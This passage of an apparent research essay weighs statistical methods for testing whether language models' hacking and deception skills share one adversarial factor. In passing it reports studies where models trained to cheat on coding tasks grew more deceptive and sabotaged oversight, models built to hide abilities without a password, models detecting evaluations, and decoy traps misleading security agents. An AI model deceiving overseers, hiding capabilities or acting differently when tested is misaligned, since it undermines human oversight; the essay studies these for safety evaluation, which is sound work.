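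If a developer works hard on agents and less on vision, its models will score high on agent benchmarks and low on vision benchmarks, and the benchmarks will appear to share a factor. The component may therefore reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities, and the calculation can't distinguish the two.

Epoch AI's method for filling in missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so the method could have copied scores within the family. Random data of the same shape would not include this effect, which is a reason for some caution about a borderline result.

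An apparent adversarial factor could arise in the same way. Hacking tests are mostly agentic tasks, so they would probably load on the Claudiness component. If the deception tests also involved long sequences of tool use, they would load on it too. The analyst would find a second component shared by hacking and deception, and the models scoring highest on it would be good at both, but the cause would be one developer's work on agents. To distinguish this from a real adversarial factor, the suite needs agentic benchmarks without an opponent. If those load on the component as strongly as hacking does, the component isn't adversarial.

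Hardy and colleagues also found that the group that submitted a model to the leaderboard accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture, which suggests that developers' choices affect scores. In the part of each score that was separate from general capability, models trained to follow instructions in a chat format did better on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and worse on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. A single training practice can evidently raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, and a different practice might move hacking and deception scores in the same direction.

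### How many factors studies have found

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to the ADeLe Team, a research group with its own system for profiling AI abilities, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance.

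Parallel analysis can miss a narrower factor, as it did in Ilić and Gignac's study. It indicated a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly. A bifactor model with an extra factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better, although Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after their original hypothesis of four group factors had failed. They also had to let three pairs of tests share variance that neither factor explained.

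Observational scaling laws, a method from 2024, predict how models will do on new tasks from the principal components of their benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticised the method for treating model size as a capability. In Kearns's replication, the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance, and in the example Kearns examined closely, it tracked the number of parameters.

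Recent studies still disagree on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Kearns's parallel analysis of 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, retained five factors. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tested one to 12 dimensions and selected four.

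| Study | Tests | Dimensions kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | One general, one group | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Drawn from 39 benchmarks | One, and a borderline second | About 50% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | One | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | One | 75% |
| Kearns | 19 subtasks | Five | 72% of the shared variance |

The choice of models explains some of the differences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers models from several years, and later models were better at everything. Removing a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores reduced the first component's share of variance from 90% to 77%. The share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, but each period had only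 seven models, and the widely quoted figure of 64% for the period after that is based on four.

Kearns found that model size has a similar influence. Removing its effect reduced the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and parallel analysis then supported six factors instead of five. Kearns also reports that combining the logit transformation with an adjustment for size replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But the transformation alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have depended more on the curved scale of the scores than on size.

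An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, cannot form a factor. The ADeLe Team gives this as one reason why studies of different model generations disagree. It also means that the number of factors may not match the number of abilities.

The choice of tests matters just as much, because a factor cannot appear unless several tests reflect it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, and scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the average of ordinary benchmarks. A suite without such tests would not reveal that this ability varies separately. None of the studies in the table was designed to include several hacking and several deception tests, so their failure to find an adversarial factor is not evidence against one.

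Extra dimensions can also be useful even when they are hard to name. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 163 tasks and fitted a modified bifactor model, which has a general factor and several others that any question could depend on. Given a new model's answers to 16 questions, the bifactor model predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points, a smaller error than that of a one-dimensional version. Zhu's three factors, by contrast, barely improved on a simple average when predicting scores on professional work.

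### Misleading trade-offs after removing the first component

Some analysts remove the first component and then study the correlations that remain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did this for its five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. It concluded that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others.

The average correlation is close to what the method produces automatically. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five leftovers add up to nearly zero. If the leftovers have similar variance across benchmarks, this forces their average correlation to be about −0.25. The previous section described the same problem for general scores that include the target benchmarks.

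For a suite of 12 benchmarks, the automatic average is −1/11, or about −0.09, so an analyst using this method could miss a weak adversarial factor. Estimating general capability from only the six ordinary benchmarks avoids this bias.

Positive correlations are harder to dismiss because the bias is negative. Two advanced tests, MATH and GPQA Diamond, had a residual correlation of 0.59 overall, but it was 0.92 in the earlier group of seven models and 0.13 in the later group. A "reasoning factor" inferred from the earlier group would therefore have had little support in the later one.

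### What might cause a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. The AI equivalent is Epoch AI's "deep" world, where improving one ability makes a model better at everything. An adversarial factor would then probably be small, because general ability would account for most of a model's skill at hacking or deceiving. Extra security training would improve deception only if it raised general ability, in which case science and coding scores should rise too.

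Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated elementary abilities and every test draws on 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 49 on average, so their scores will correlate at 49/70 = 0.70. The first component of twelve such tests would account for about 73% of the variance, although on average only one or two of the 100 abilities would affect all twelve.

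On Thomson's account, an adversarial factor would be an unusually large overlap between the elementary abilities used in hacking and those used in deception. If the two shared 56 abilities instead of 49, their scores would correlate at 0.80. The extra seven might include keeping track of what someone else knows, or looking for an unguarded route to a goal. Some would probably also help with teaching or negotiation, so they need not be specific to conflict. Security training would improve deception to the extent that it exercised the shared abilities, and it might barely change science scores.

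The remaining explanation is that developers train their models on everything at once, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world. A company with more money, data and skilled staff produces models that are better at maths, coding and hacking, even if progress on each requires separate work. Burnham considers the Claudiness component weak evidence for this view, because Anthropic's success with agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. If the view is right, an adversarial factor would show only that developers who invest in security also tend to invest in tasks like negotiation, and training one model further on security would not improve its skill at deception.

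*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that a strong general factor among models released within a few months of one another counts against a purely statistical explanation, because there is little time trend to create it. This conclusion seems hasty to me, because developers with unequal resources, all training on the same broad range of tasks, would produce a strong factor even among models released in the same month.

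Burnham suggests a better test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on follow general capability. The results from Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to this. Across ten models, the average of their three adapted psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if a single ability underlay both. The image version of Raven's matrices did not follow the pattern, and nobody knows how much similar material the models saw in training.

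## Comparing models within one family

Regression and factor analysis treat every model as independent evidence, but many models are closely related. A developer may release one base model in five sizes, update it twice a year and let other people fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples). These models all inherit the base model's strengths and weaknesses. Comparing them only with one another removes the effect of whatever they have in common.

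### Why related models are not independent evidence

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at more than 350 models and found that two models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were of similar size. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used methods from genetics to build a family tree of 156 models from the similarity of their outputs. The tree matched the known relationships between the models, and a model's position on it helped predict its benchmark scores.

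Models from the same family add less information than the same number of unrelated models. For a correlation, the effective number of models is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)s₁s₂, where m is the number of models per family, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of variance in the two scores that lie between families. Suppose 30 models come from five families of six, and 80% of the variance in both scores lies between families. The divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.64 = 4.2, so the 30 models give about as much information as seven unrelated ones. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.70 would then run from about −0.1 to 0.95, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 for 30 unrelated models.

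Biologists and linguists have the same difficulty because species and languages inherit traits from common ancestors. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) credits Joseph Felsenstein with a 1985 solution, analysing differences between relatives instead of the raw traits. Two sister species share their evolutionary history until they split, so the difference between them must have arisen afterwards, independently of the difference between any other pair.

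A comparison between two models holds more constant when the models are more closely related. Two fine-tunes of one base model have the same architecture, size and pretraining. Two models of different sizes from one release usually have the same developer, release date and broad approach to refusals, but the larger one was trained with more compute.

### Subtracting family averages

The simplest design is to subtract each family's average from its members' scores and correlate the differences. This example uses three invented families, each with four fine-tunes of one base model. Each cell gives a hacking score and then a deception score.

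| Family | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14, 33 | 18, 25 | 22, 34 | 26, 28 | 20, 30 |
| Q | 34, 47 | 38, 54 | 42, 45 | 46, 54 | 40, 50 |
| R | 54, 72 | 58, 66 | 62, 74 | 66, 68 | 60, 70 |

Across all 12 models, hacking and deception scores correlate at 0.94. The within-family correlation instead uses each model's difference from its family's average. Model 1 in family P is 6 below average on hacking and 3 above on deception, so the product of its differences is −18. These products add up to −12 in family P, 24 in Q and −8 in R, for a total of 4. Across all models, the squared hacking differences add up to 240 and the squared deception differences to 160, so the within-family correlation is 4/√(240 × 160) = 0.02. Families with higher hacking scores also have higher deception scores, but within a family, hacking scores barely predict deception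 scores.

The 0.94 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from the order of three families. Even if the two tests were unrelated, the families would rank in the same order on both one time in six. The 0.02 correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.6 after allowing for the three family averages. A real study would therefore need many more families or many more models in each.

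### Correlating changes between successive versions

Another way to remove what a family's models have in common is to subtract each version's scores from the next version's, which cancels the effect of anything that stays the same between the two. If an update raises the hacking score by 12 points and the deception score by 3, it contributes the pair (12, 3). The analyst then correlates these pairs across updates from many developers.

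Measurement error makes up a larger share of the change between two model versions' scores than of the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from the other does not cancel the error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and successive versions' scores correlate at 0.8 on each, the reliability of the changes is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 between the changes on the two tests would then appear as 0.3.

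Consecutive changes also share a score. A lucky score for version 2 makes the improvement from version 1 look too big and the improvement to version 3 look too small. Using separate pairs, such as versions 1–2 and 3–4, avoids this but throws away data.

The bigger problem is that some updates are much larger than others. A minor release might add two points to every test and a major one 15, and the changes in hacking and deception scores would then correlate strongly only because the updates differ in size. The analyst should therefore regress both changes on the change in general capability before correlating them.

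### Comparing a base model with its fine-tunes

Fine-tunes of one base model offer the tightest control, since they differ only in what happened after pretraining. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a common cause of scores on six benchmarks, using a dataset of more than 1,500 models. A strong base raises the scores of all its fine-tunes on every benchmark, which can make two skills look connected when neither affects the other. The researchers analysed the fine-tunes of four popular bases separately and inferred a chain in which general problem-solving improves instruction-following, which in turn improves advanced maths.

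They also tested part of the chain directly. Fine-tuning three models on roughly 500 examples of following instructions raised their scores on hard maths problems. So when a fine-tuned model does better on a maths test, it may only have become better at doing what the question asks, and the same could easily happen with a deception test. (The first link in the chain is less secure. When Jin and colleagues added two more bases, the general problem-solving factor turned into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following.)

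*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gives a good example of comparing base models with their descendants. It tested open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 conversations, asking whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It used the same metric as *EvalDetectBench*, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, and human annotators in an earlier study scored 0.819.

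Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to respond to requests, raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within families. Across the whole set of models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. On that trend, instruction tuning raised the score as much as making the model 5 to 270 times larger would. Turning on extended reasoning changed the Qwen3 models' scores by less than 0.015.

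I doubt that awareness of being tested explains all of the gain. A base model has had little practice at answering questions, so instruction tuning may simply have taught it to answer this one. The tuned models also relied heavily on format. On a second dataset, which varied a prompt's style separately from its purpose, scores fell to roughly chance level, from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma2-9B-Instruct and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

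### What family comparisons leave confounded

Models of different sizes within a family differ in general capability, so subtracting the family average does not remove those differences. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, across 4,576 models, and 0.97 within the Qwen family.

Analysts can control for general capability within families by subtracting family averages from the hacking, deception and general capability scores, then calculating a partial correlation. Suppose that within families, hacking and deception correlate at 0.60 and each correlates at 0.80 with general capability. The partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.64)/0.36 = −0.11. An analyst who only subtracted family averages would have seen the 0.60 correlation and might have concluded that hacking and deception draw on a shared skill.

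This adjustment makes measurement error more serious. A general capability score is less reliable among similar models, and low reliability can change the sign of a partial correlation (see the regression section).

A narrow range of ability also weakens correlations directly. If hacking and deception correlate at 0.70 across all models, and the analyst picks a group with half the full set's spread in hacking scores, the expected correlation falls to about 0.44. A low correlation within a family is therefore poor evidence that two skills are unrelated. Narrow ranges may be one reason why *Safety, or Just Capability?* found only a weak average correlation between capability and safety within developers.

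The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and MuSR, which test mathematics and reasoning over long stories, correlated at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known ones. Among the subset's models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68. They call this a Simpson's paradox, meaning that a relation in the pooled data reverses within groups, and they attribute it largely to model size. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the subset, so other differences between the two sets of models, such as how developers trained them, must also matter.

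Comparing successive versions of a model does not solve the earlier problem of a developer adding security exercises and negotiation games together, because each update changes many training choices at once.

The boundaries of a family aren't always clear, either. *Computational Typology* (2025), a work on comparing languages statistically, points out that adjustments for family ignore the branches within each family and assume that all families are equally close-knit. Linguists increasingly use full family trees instead. Language models are hard to place on a tree because they are often trained on other models' outputs. Cisco's security model, described in the first section, descends from Llama, but Yang and colleagues generated about two million of its training examples with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

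### Specialised training as a test

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the models themselves. If a researcher trains a model on security tasks while its general capability stays the same, the adversarial-reasoning hypothesis predicts that the model will get better at deception. Because the researcher controls the training, nobody has to guess which of a developer's many choices changed the scores.

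The experiment needs a control, because training on one task often improves performance on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on single categories of puzzle and tested them on the rest. Training on games produced gains of 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on cognition tasks, even though the models did poorly at the games. Training on capture-the-flag challenges could likewise improve planning or tool use, which might be enough to raise a deception score.

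A suitable control is a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on ordinary software tasks, which have no opponent. Here are some invented results:

| Model | Hacking | General capability | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Copy trained on security | 40 | 62 | 56 |
| Copy trained on ordinary software | 24 | 62 | 55 |

The six-point rise in deception would look like transfer from hacking without the control, but the control leaves only one point to explain. If the two copies had ended up with different general scores, the researcher could have compared saved versions from earlier in training with matching scores.

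A one-point difference between the copies is well within the margin of error, which is about seven points with 400 deception trials per copy. Detecting a true difference of five points 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 trials per copy. The researcher should also repeat the training several times from different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce different results.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec models show how hard it is to change only one thing between models. Cisco first trained the Llama 3.1 8B base on 8 billion tokens of security text, then made one version that answers directly (Instruct) and another that reasons first (Reasoning). The table compares them with Meta's chat model built on the same base, using scores from Yang and colleagues.

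| Test | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec Instruct | Foundation-Sec Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying vulnerabilities | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Identifying attack techniques | 13.2 | 35.8 | 49.1 |
| Security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 82.3 | 82.3 | 79.9 |
| Multi-step questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 49.6 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
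| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 25.4 | 33.1 | 62.6 |

The Instruct model is a better choice for this experiment than the Reasoning model, although the Reasoning model is better at security analysis. The Instruct model's general scores are closer to those of Meta's model, and it still gained 17 points at classifying vulnerabilities. The Reasoning model's maths and coding scores barely differ from those of Meta's model, but it is much better at multi-step questions and at writing answers that people prefer. Better writing alone might make a model more persuasive. Over a quarter of the examples in the first stage of the Reasoning model's fine-tuning were about security, and about a third were about maths and coding.

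Even the security gains are narrow, since scores on SecBench, a broad test of security knowledge, fell slightly in both Cisco models. These tests cover only knowledge and analysis, so a researcher would have to measure hacking skill separately before looking for transfer.

Other projects have trained models on hacking itself. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 486 successful hacking attempts by two stronger models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models from three families on 9,464 synthetic records of hacking attempts. Both projects tested their trained models on the same three capture-the-flag benchmarks, so these models are natural candidates for deception tests before and after training.

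SWE-agent-LM, one of the *Cyber-Zero* families, was already trained as a software agent, so further training on hacking should teach it less about using tools in general. If its deception skill still rose, that would be better evidence for a shared adversarial skill than the same rise in an ordinary chat model.

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured deception or strategic reasoning before and after security training, although such work may exist. The strongest design in this section therefore seems to have no results yet.

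### Changes in willingness after narrow training

Several studies are easy to confuse with this kind of comparison because they found that narrow training on code made models more deceptive. The best-known effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code behaves badly on unrelated questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites evidence that training on insecure code or subtle factual errors can lead to broad dishonesty.

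These results concern willingness to misbehave, and a model that lies more often after such training may be no better at avoiding detection. Training on the insecure code in these experiments also gives the model no practice at hacking, because it learns to write flaws into programs but never has to exploit them.

The effect is also less general than early reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds. Models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early produced the skill without the misalignment.

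*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies behavior closer to hacking. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. In a separate experiment, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Such a quick reversal suggests a change in what the model is inclined to do, since losing a skill would probably take more training.

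Training a model to lie may not produce skilled lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that simple attempts to make a model lie more often may increase only simple deception. Its examples include models that UK AISI researchers built to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Such a model could be responding by reflex, without considering what anyone else believes.

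A model's willingness to carry out harmful requests can change without any change in its skills. Yang and colleagues gave the Reasoning model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. It handled 54% of them safely with no system prompt (instructions given before a conversation) and 93% with a suitable one. The model's weights were the same both times, so its underlying skills were too.

An experiment on transfer should therefore score skill at deception separately from willingness to deceive. If security training raised only willingness, the result would matter for safety but would not support the adversarial-reasoning hypothesis.

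### Whether scheming-related skills form one trait

Deception may also be too narrow an outcome. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists situational awareness, pursuit of goals, and an understanding of what others believe as abilities that strategic deception requires. One reason not to combine tests of all three into a single scheming score is that, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, even evaluation awareness, which is only one part of situational awareness, did not behave like a single trait.

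Its six measures included how well a model spots tests in ordinary transcripts, how well it spots them without format clues, how clearly its internal activations separate tests from real use, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes its behaviour. Spotting tests in ordinary transcripts had a rank correlation of −0.18 with spotting them without format clues, and −0.11 with how clearly the activations separated tests from real use.

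Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, at −0.79. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was reframed. The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Neither check removes differences between families, however, so thorough training by certain developers could explain the correlation.

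If all six measures had loaded at 0.7 on one trait, each pair would have correlated at about 0.49. With around 34 models per pair, about 13 of the 15 correlations should have been significant. The study found far fewer, so it is unlikely that all six tests measure a single trait well.

The tests could still be measuring a shared trait badly. If each test had a loading of 0.4 on that trait, the pairs would correlate at 0.16 and only about two would be significant, which is close to the actual result. Several of the tests were poor at telling models apart. On the dataset that separated format from purpose, the best model scored only 0.622. The study also counts each Qwen3 model twice, with and without extended reasoning, so it has fewer independent models than its total. All of its models are small by current standards, and the skills may correlate more strongly in frontier models.

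Until someone shows that the deception and awareness scores are related, it is safer to keep them separate. Averaging unrelated measures would weaken any correlation between hacking and one of them. If hacking correlated at 0.5 with deception skill and at zero with two unrelated measures of awareness, its correlation with the average of all three would be only 0.29.

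## Analysing individual test items

Two models with the same benchmark score may have solved different items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard. A small Phi model got 3,253 items right and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other wrong.

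Models with an adversarial skill should do unusually well on items that involve an opponent, whichever benchmark the items come from. Researchers can look for this pattern directly by analysing individual items, whereas a total hacking score combines a few tasks that involve outwitting someone with many that don't.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory can also describe single items. Its two-parameter model uses the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict the chance that a model solves an item:

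chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(G − D)))

G is the model's general ability, on a scale where the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and D is the item's difficulty. The slope, a, is called the item's discrimination. If D is 0 and a is 1.2, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 77% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 succeeds 23% of the time. If a is only 0.3, the rates are 57% and 43%, so the result on that item is weak evidence of a model's ability.

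An item's difficulty differs from its failure rate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that judging difficulty also requires knowing how capable the failing models are. An easy item can have a high failure rate if mostly weak models attempted it.

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted one to 250 security tasks. For the task of median difficulty, the model predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. On 66 tasks, even the best agent had a predicted chance of success below 50%. Because every agent had attempted every task four times, the model ranked the agents in the same order as their average success rates did. The model added a common scale for agents and tasks. It could not have revealed a second skill, because it assumes that an agent that is better overall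 has a better chance on every task.

### Adding an adversarial ability

To allow for a second skill, we give each item a loading on each ability, as Krumdick and colleagues do for any number of abilities:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aG + bA − d)))

A is the model's adversarial ability, and a and b are the item's loadings on the two abilities. The last term, d, makes the item harder for every model. This model is the item-level version of the bifactor model for whole benchmarks.

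Take an item with a general loading of 1.2, an adversarial loading of 0.8 and d equal to 0. Its matched item has no opponent, so its adversarial loading is 0. Models X and Y have the same general ability but differ in adversarial ability:

| Model | General ability | Adversarial ability | Success with an opponent | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Y | 1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

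The sum in the exponent is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 for Model X, which gives a chance of 0.60, and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for Model Y, which gives 0.88. On the matched item, the sum is 1.2 for both models, so they look identical.

These sums are logits, which don't bunch together near 0% and 100% as percentages do. If both models had a general ability of 3, their chances against the opponent would be 94% and 99%, but their logits would still differ by 1.6.

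### The matched-item design

The example suggests building a test from pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair are the same length and require the same tools and domain knowledge, but only one has an opponent who reacts or whom the model must mislead.

A security item could use a toy file system with 20 folders, one of which contains a harmless marker file. The model has ten commands to find the marker, which moves after each command. In the version with an opponent, a guard program tracks the model's searches and moves the marker to the folder it predicts the model is least likely to search next. In the matched version, the marker follows a fixed timetable that the model can work out from a log.

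Deception could be tested with a hidden-role game in which one of six rooms contains a treasure. The model is told which room and draws a secret card that makes it a guide or a saboteur. It then writes three clues for another player, who picks a room. A guide wins if the player finds the treasure, and a saboteur wins otherwise. The player never sees the card, so the same clues would have the same effect in either role. The rules state the aim and allow bluffing, which should keep refusals rare.

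The game is the stricter comparison, because both roles require the model to work out what the player will believe. In the file system, only one version involves another agent, so a model might do well on that version because it is good at predicting others. A third version, in which a helper program moves the marker to where it expects the model to look, would help to separate this ability from adversarial skill.

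For each model, the tester subtracts the log-odds of success on the matched items from the log-odds on the items with an opponent. This gives one shift for security and one for the game. Models X and Y would have security shifts of −0.8 and +0.8. If the adversarial-reasoning hypothesis is right, the two shifts should correlate positively across models. An opponent may make the tasks harder for every model, but that lowers all their log-odds by the same amount and doesn't change the correlation.

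This design avoids the main weakness of regression, noise in a shared general score. Each shift has its own control items, so noise only weakens the correlation, though it can do so considerably. With 50 pairs of equally difficult items, the standard error of each shift is about half a logit, and even a perfect correlation would appear as roughly 0.7. Using 200 pairs would halve the standard error.

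The design can still mislead if the versions with an opponent depend more on general ability than the versions without one. Suppose their general loadings are 1.5 and 1.2, and the adversarial loading is zero. A model with a general ability of 1 would have a shift of +0.3 on both kinds of pair, and a model with an ability of −1 would have a shift of −0.3. Apart from noise, the two shifts would correlate perfectly even though adversarial skill had no effect on them. Testers should check whether the shifts rise with general ability, and control for it if they do.

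### A security test with decoys

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design in security. It uses 11 small web challenges and 14 traps, such as a note that points to a fake administrator page. A trap changes what the agent reads but leaves the real weakness, the solution and the flag unchanged. Six models attempted the clean versions and captured 41% of the flags. Three of them then faced every trap, and GPT-5 faced the five most damaging ones. The published comparison covers the five challenges that models solved most often.

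Without traps, DeepSeek-V4 Flash captured 24 of 25 flags on those five challenges, Gemma-4 31B captured 22, and GPT-OSS 120B captured 19. The traps barely affected Gemma's success but reduced DeepSeek's more. GPT-OSS fared worst, and the traps that tried to redirect its search typically reduced its successes by between half and two-thirds. A second ability would produce this kind of pattern, but three models are far too few to establish one, and Gemma was the stronger model across all 11 challenges.

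Agents that found the flag despite the traps typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Success rates don't measure this extra effort, so a test of adversarial skill should probably record it too, especially for strong models that solve nearly everything.

*AgentLSD* measures only part of what the hypothesis requires. Its traps are fixed before each run and don't react to the agent. The agent is also the target of the deception, and a model that is hard to mislead isn't necessarily good at misleading others.

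### Rating adversarial demand before seeing results

Most existing items don't come in matched pairs, but raters can still judge how much each one depends on outwitting someone. They need to do this before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, an analyst could pick out the items that good hackers solved and then label them adversarial. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) makes a similar objection to exploratory models, in which researchers derive the dimensions from the responses and interpret them later. It instead specifies in advance which items load on which factor, so that the data can reject the hypothesis.

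Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, show how to rate large numbers of items. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each running from 0 to 5 or above, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. For example, a classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get a 4 for mind modelling and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

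The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, used the ratings to predict which items each of 15 models would solve. On kinds of task the predictor had not seen, it ranked a solved item above an unsolved one with a probability between 0.73 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5.

Mind modelling is the nearest of these scales to adversarial demand, but it applies equally to teaching and teamwork. It also seems closely tied to general ability, since Zhou and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning were better at it as well as at logic and mathematics. A study of adversarial reasoning would need a scale of its own, perhaps like this one:

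| Level | What the item requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody else affects the outcome |
| 1 | Getting past an obstacle that someone set up in advance |
| 2 | Recognising decoys that someone planted to mislead |
| 3 | Beating an opponent who reacts by simple rules |
| 4 | Beating an opponent who tries to predict the model's plans |
| 5 | Making a suspicious opponent believe something false |

On this scale, most capture-the-flag challenges would be at level 1 and those in *AgentLSD* at level 2. At least two raters should score every item without seeing any model's results, and the tester should drop items on which the raters disagree by more than one level. The raters should also score each item for length, tools and knowledge, since adversarial items may just be longer. Zhou and colleagues have a separate scale, called volume, for tasks that are hard mainly because they contain many easy parts.

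For simple games, simulation can replace human judgement. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 betting games with cards and had simple programs play them against one another. They used these simulations, and no language model results, to calculate each game's opponent dependence, which is how much the relative value of the moves changes with the opponent. If the same move is best against everyone, opponent dependence is low.

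Twelve language models then played more than 40,000 matches. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was wider in games where the best move depended more on how the rest of the deal would unfold, but narrower in games where it depended more on the opponent. When a model's reasoning dealt more with the opponent, the model did not gain more in the games where the opponent mattered most. Each match lasted one deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had little chance to learn about an opponent.

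One result from *GENSTRAT* looks like evidence of a distinct strategic skill. Shadarevian and colleagues used the same software to build six new games, including a market and a negotiation. Across ten models, strength at the betting games had a partial rank correlation of 0.90 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.00) with strength at the new games, after controlling for LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes for chat answers.

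LMArena is a weak control for general capability, because people's preferences in chat depend partly on style. All the games required models to follow an unfamiliar rulebook and plan several moves ahead. Since opponent dependence did not favour the stronger models, the games more likely share a demand for planning than for outwitting an opponent. Controlling for scores on hard reasoning tests would be a good way to check this.

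### Differential item functioning

Rated items also allow a test that psychologists developed to find unfair exam questions. An item shows differential item functioning if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of solving it. A difference in the groups' overall ability does not cause this by itself, because the test compares only test-takers of similar ability.

To apply the test to adversarial reasoning, the analyst would:

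1. Estimate each model's general ability from items without an opponent.
2. Use the security pairs to divide models into those with a positive shift and those with a negative one.
3. Sort the models into bands of similar general ability.
4. Within each band, compare how often the two groups succeed on deception items with an opponent.

Suppose there are 40 models in two ability bands, and one deception item gives these results:

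| Ability band | Positive security shift | Negative security shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 of 10 succeed | 3 of 10 succeed |
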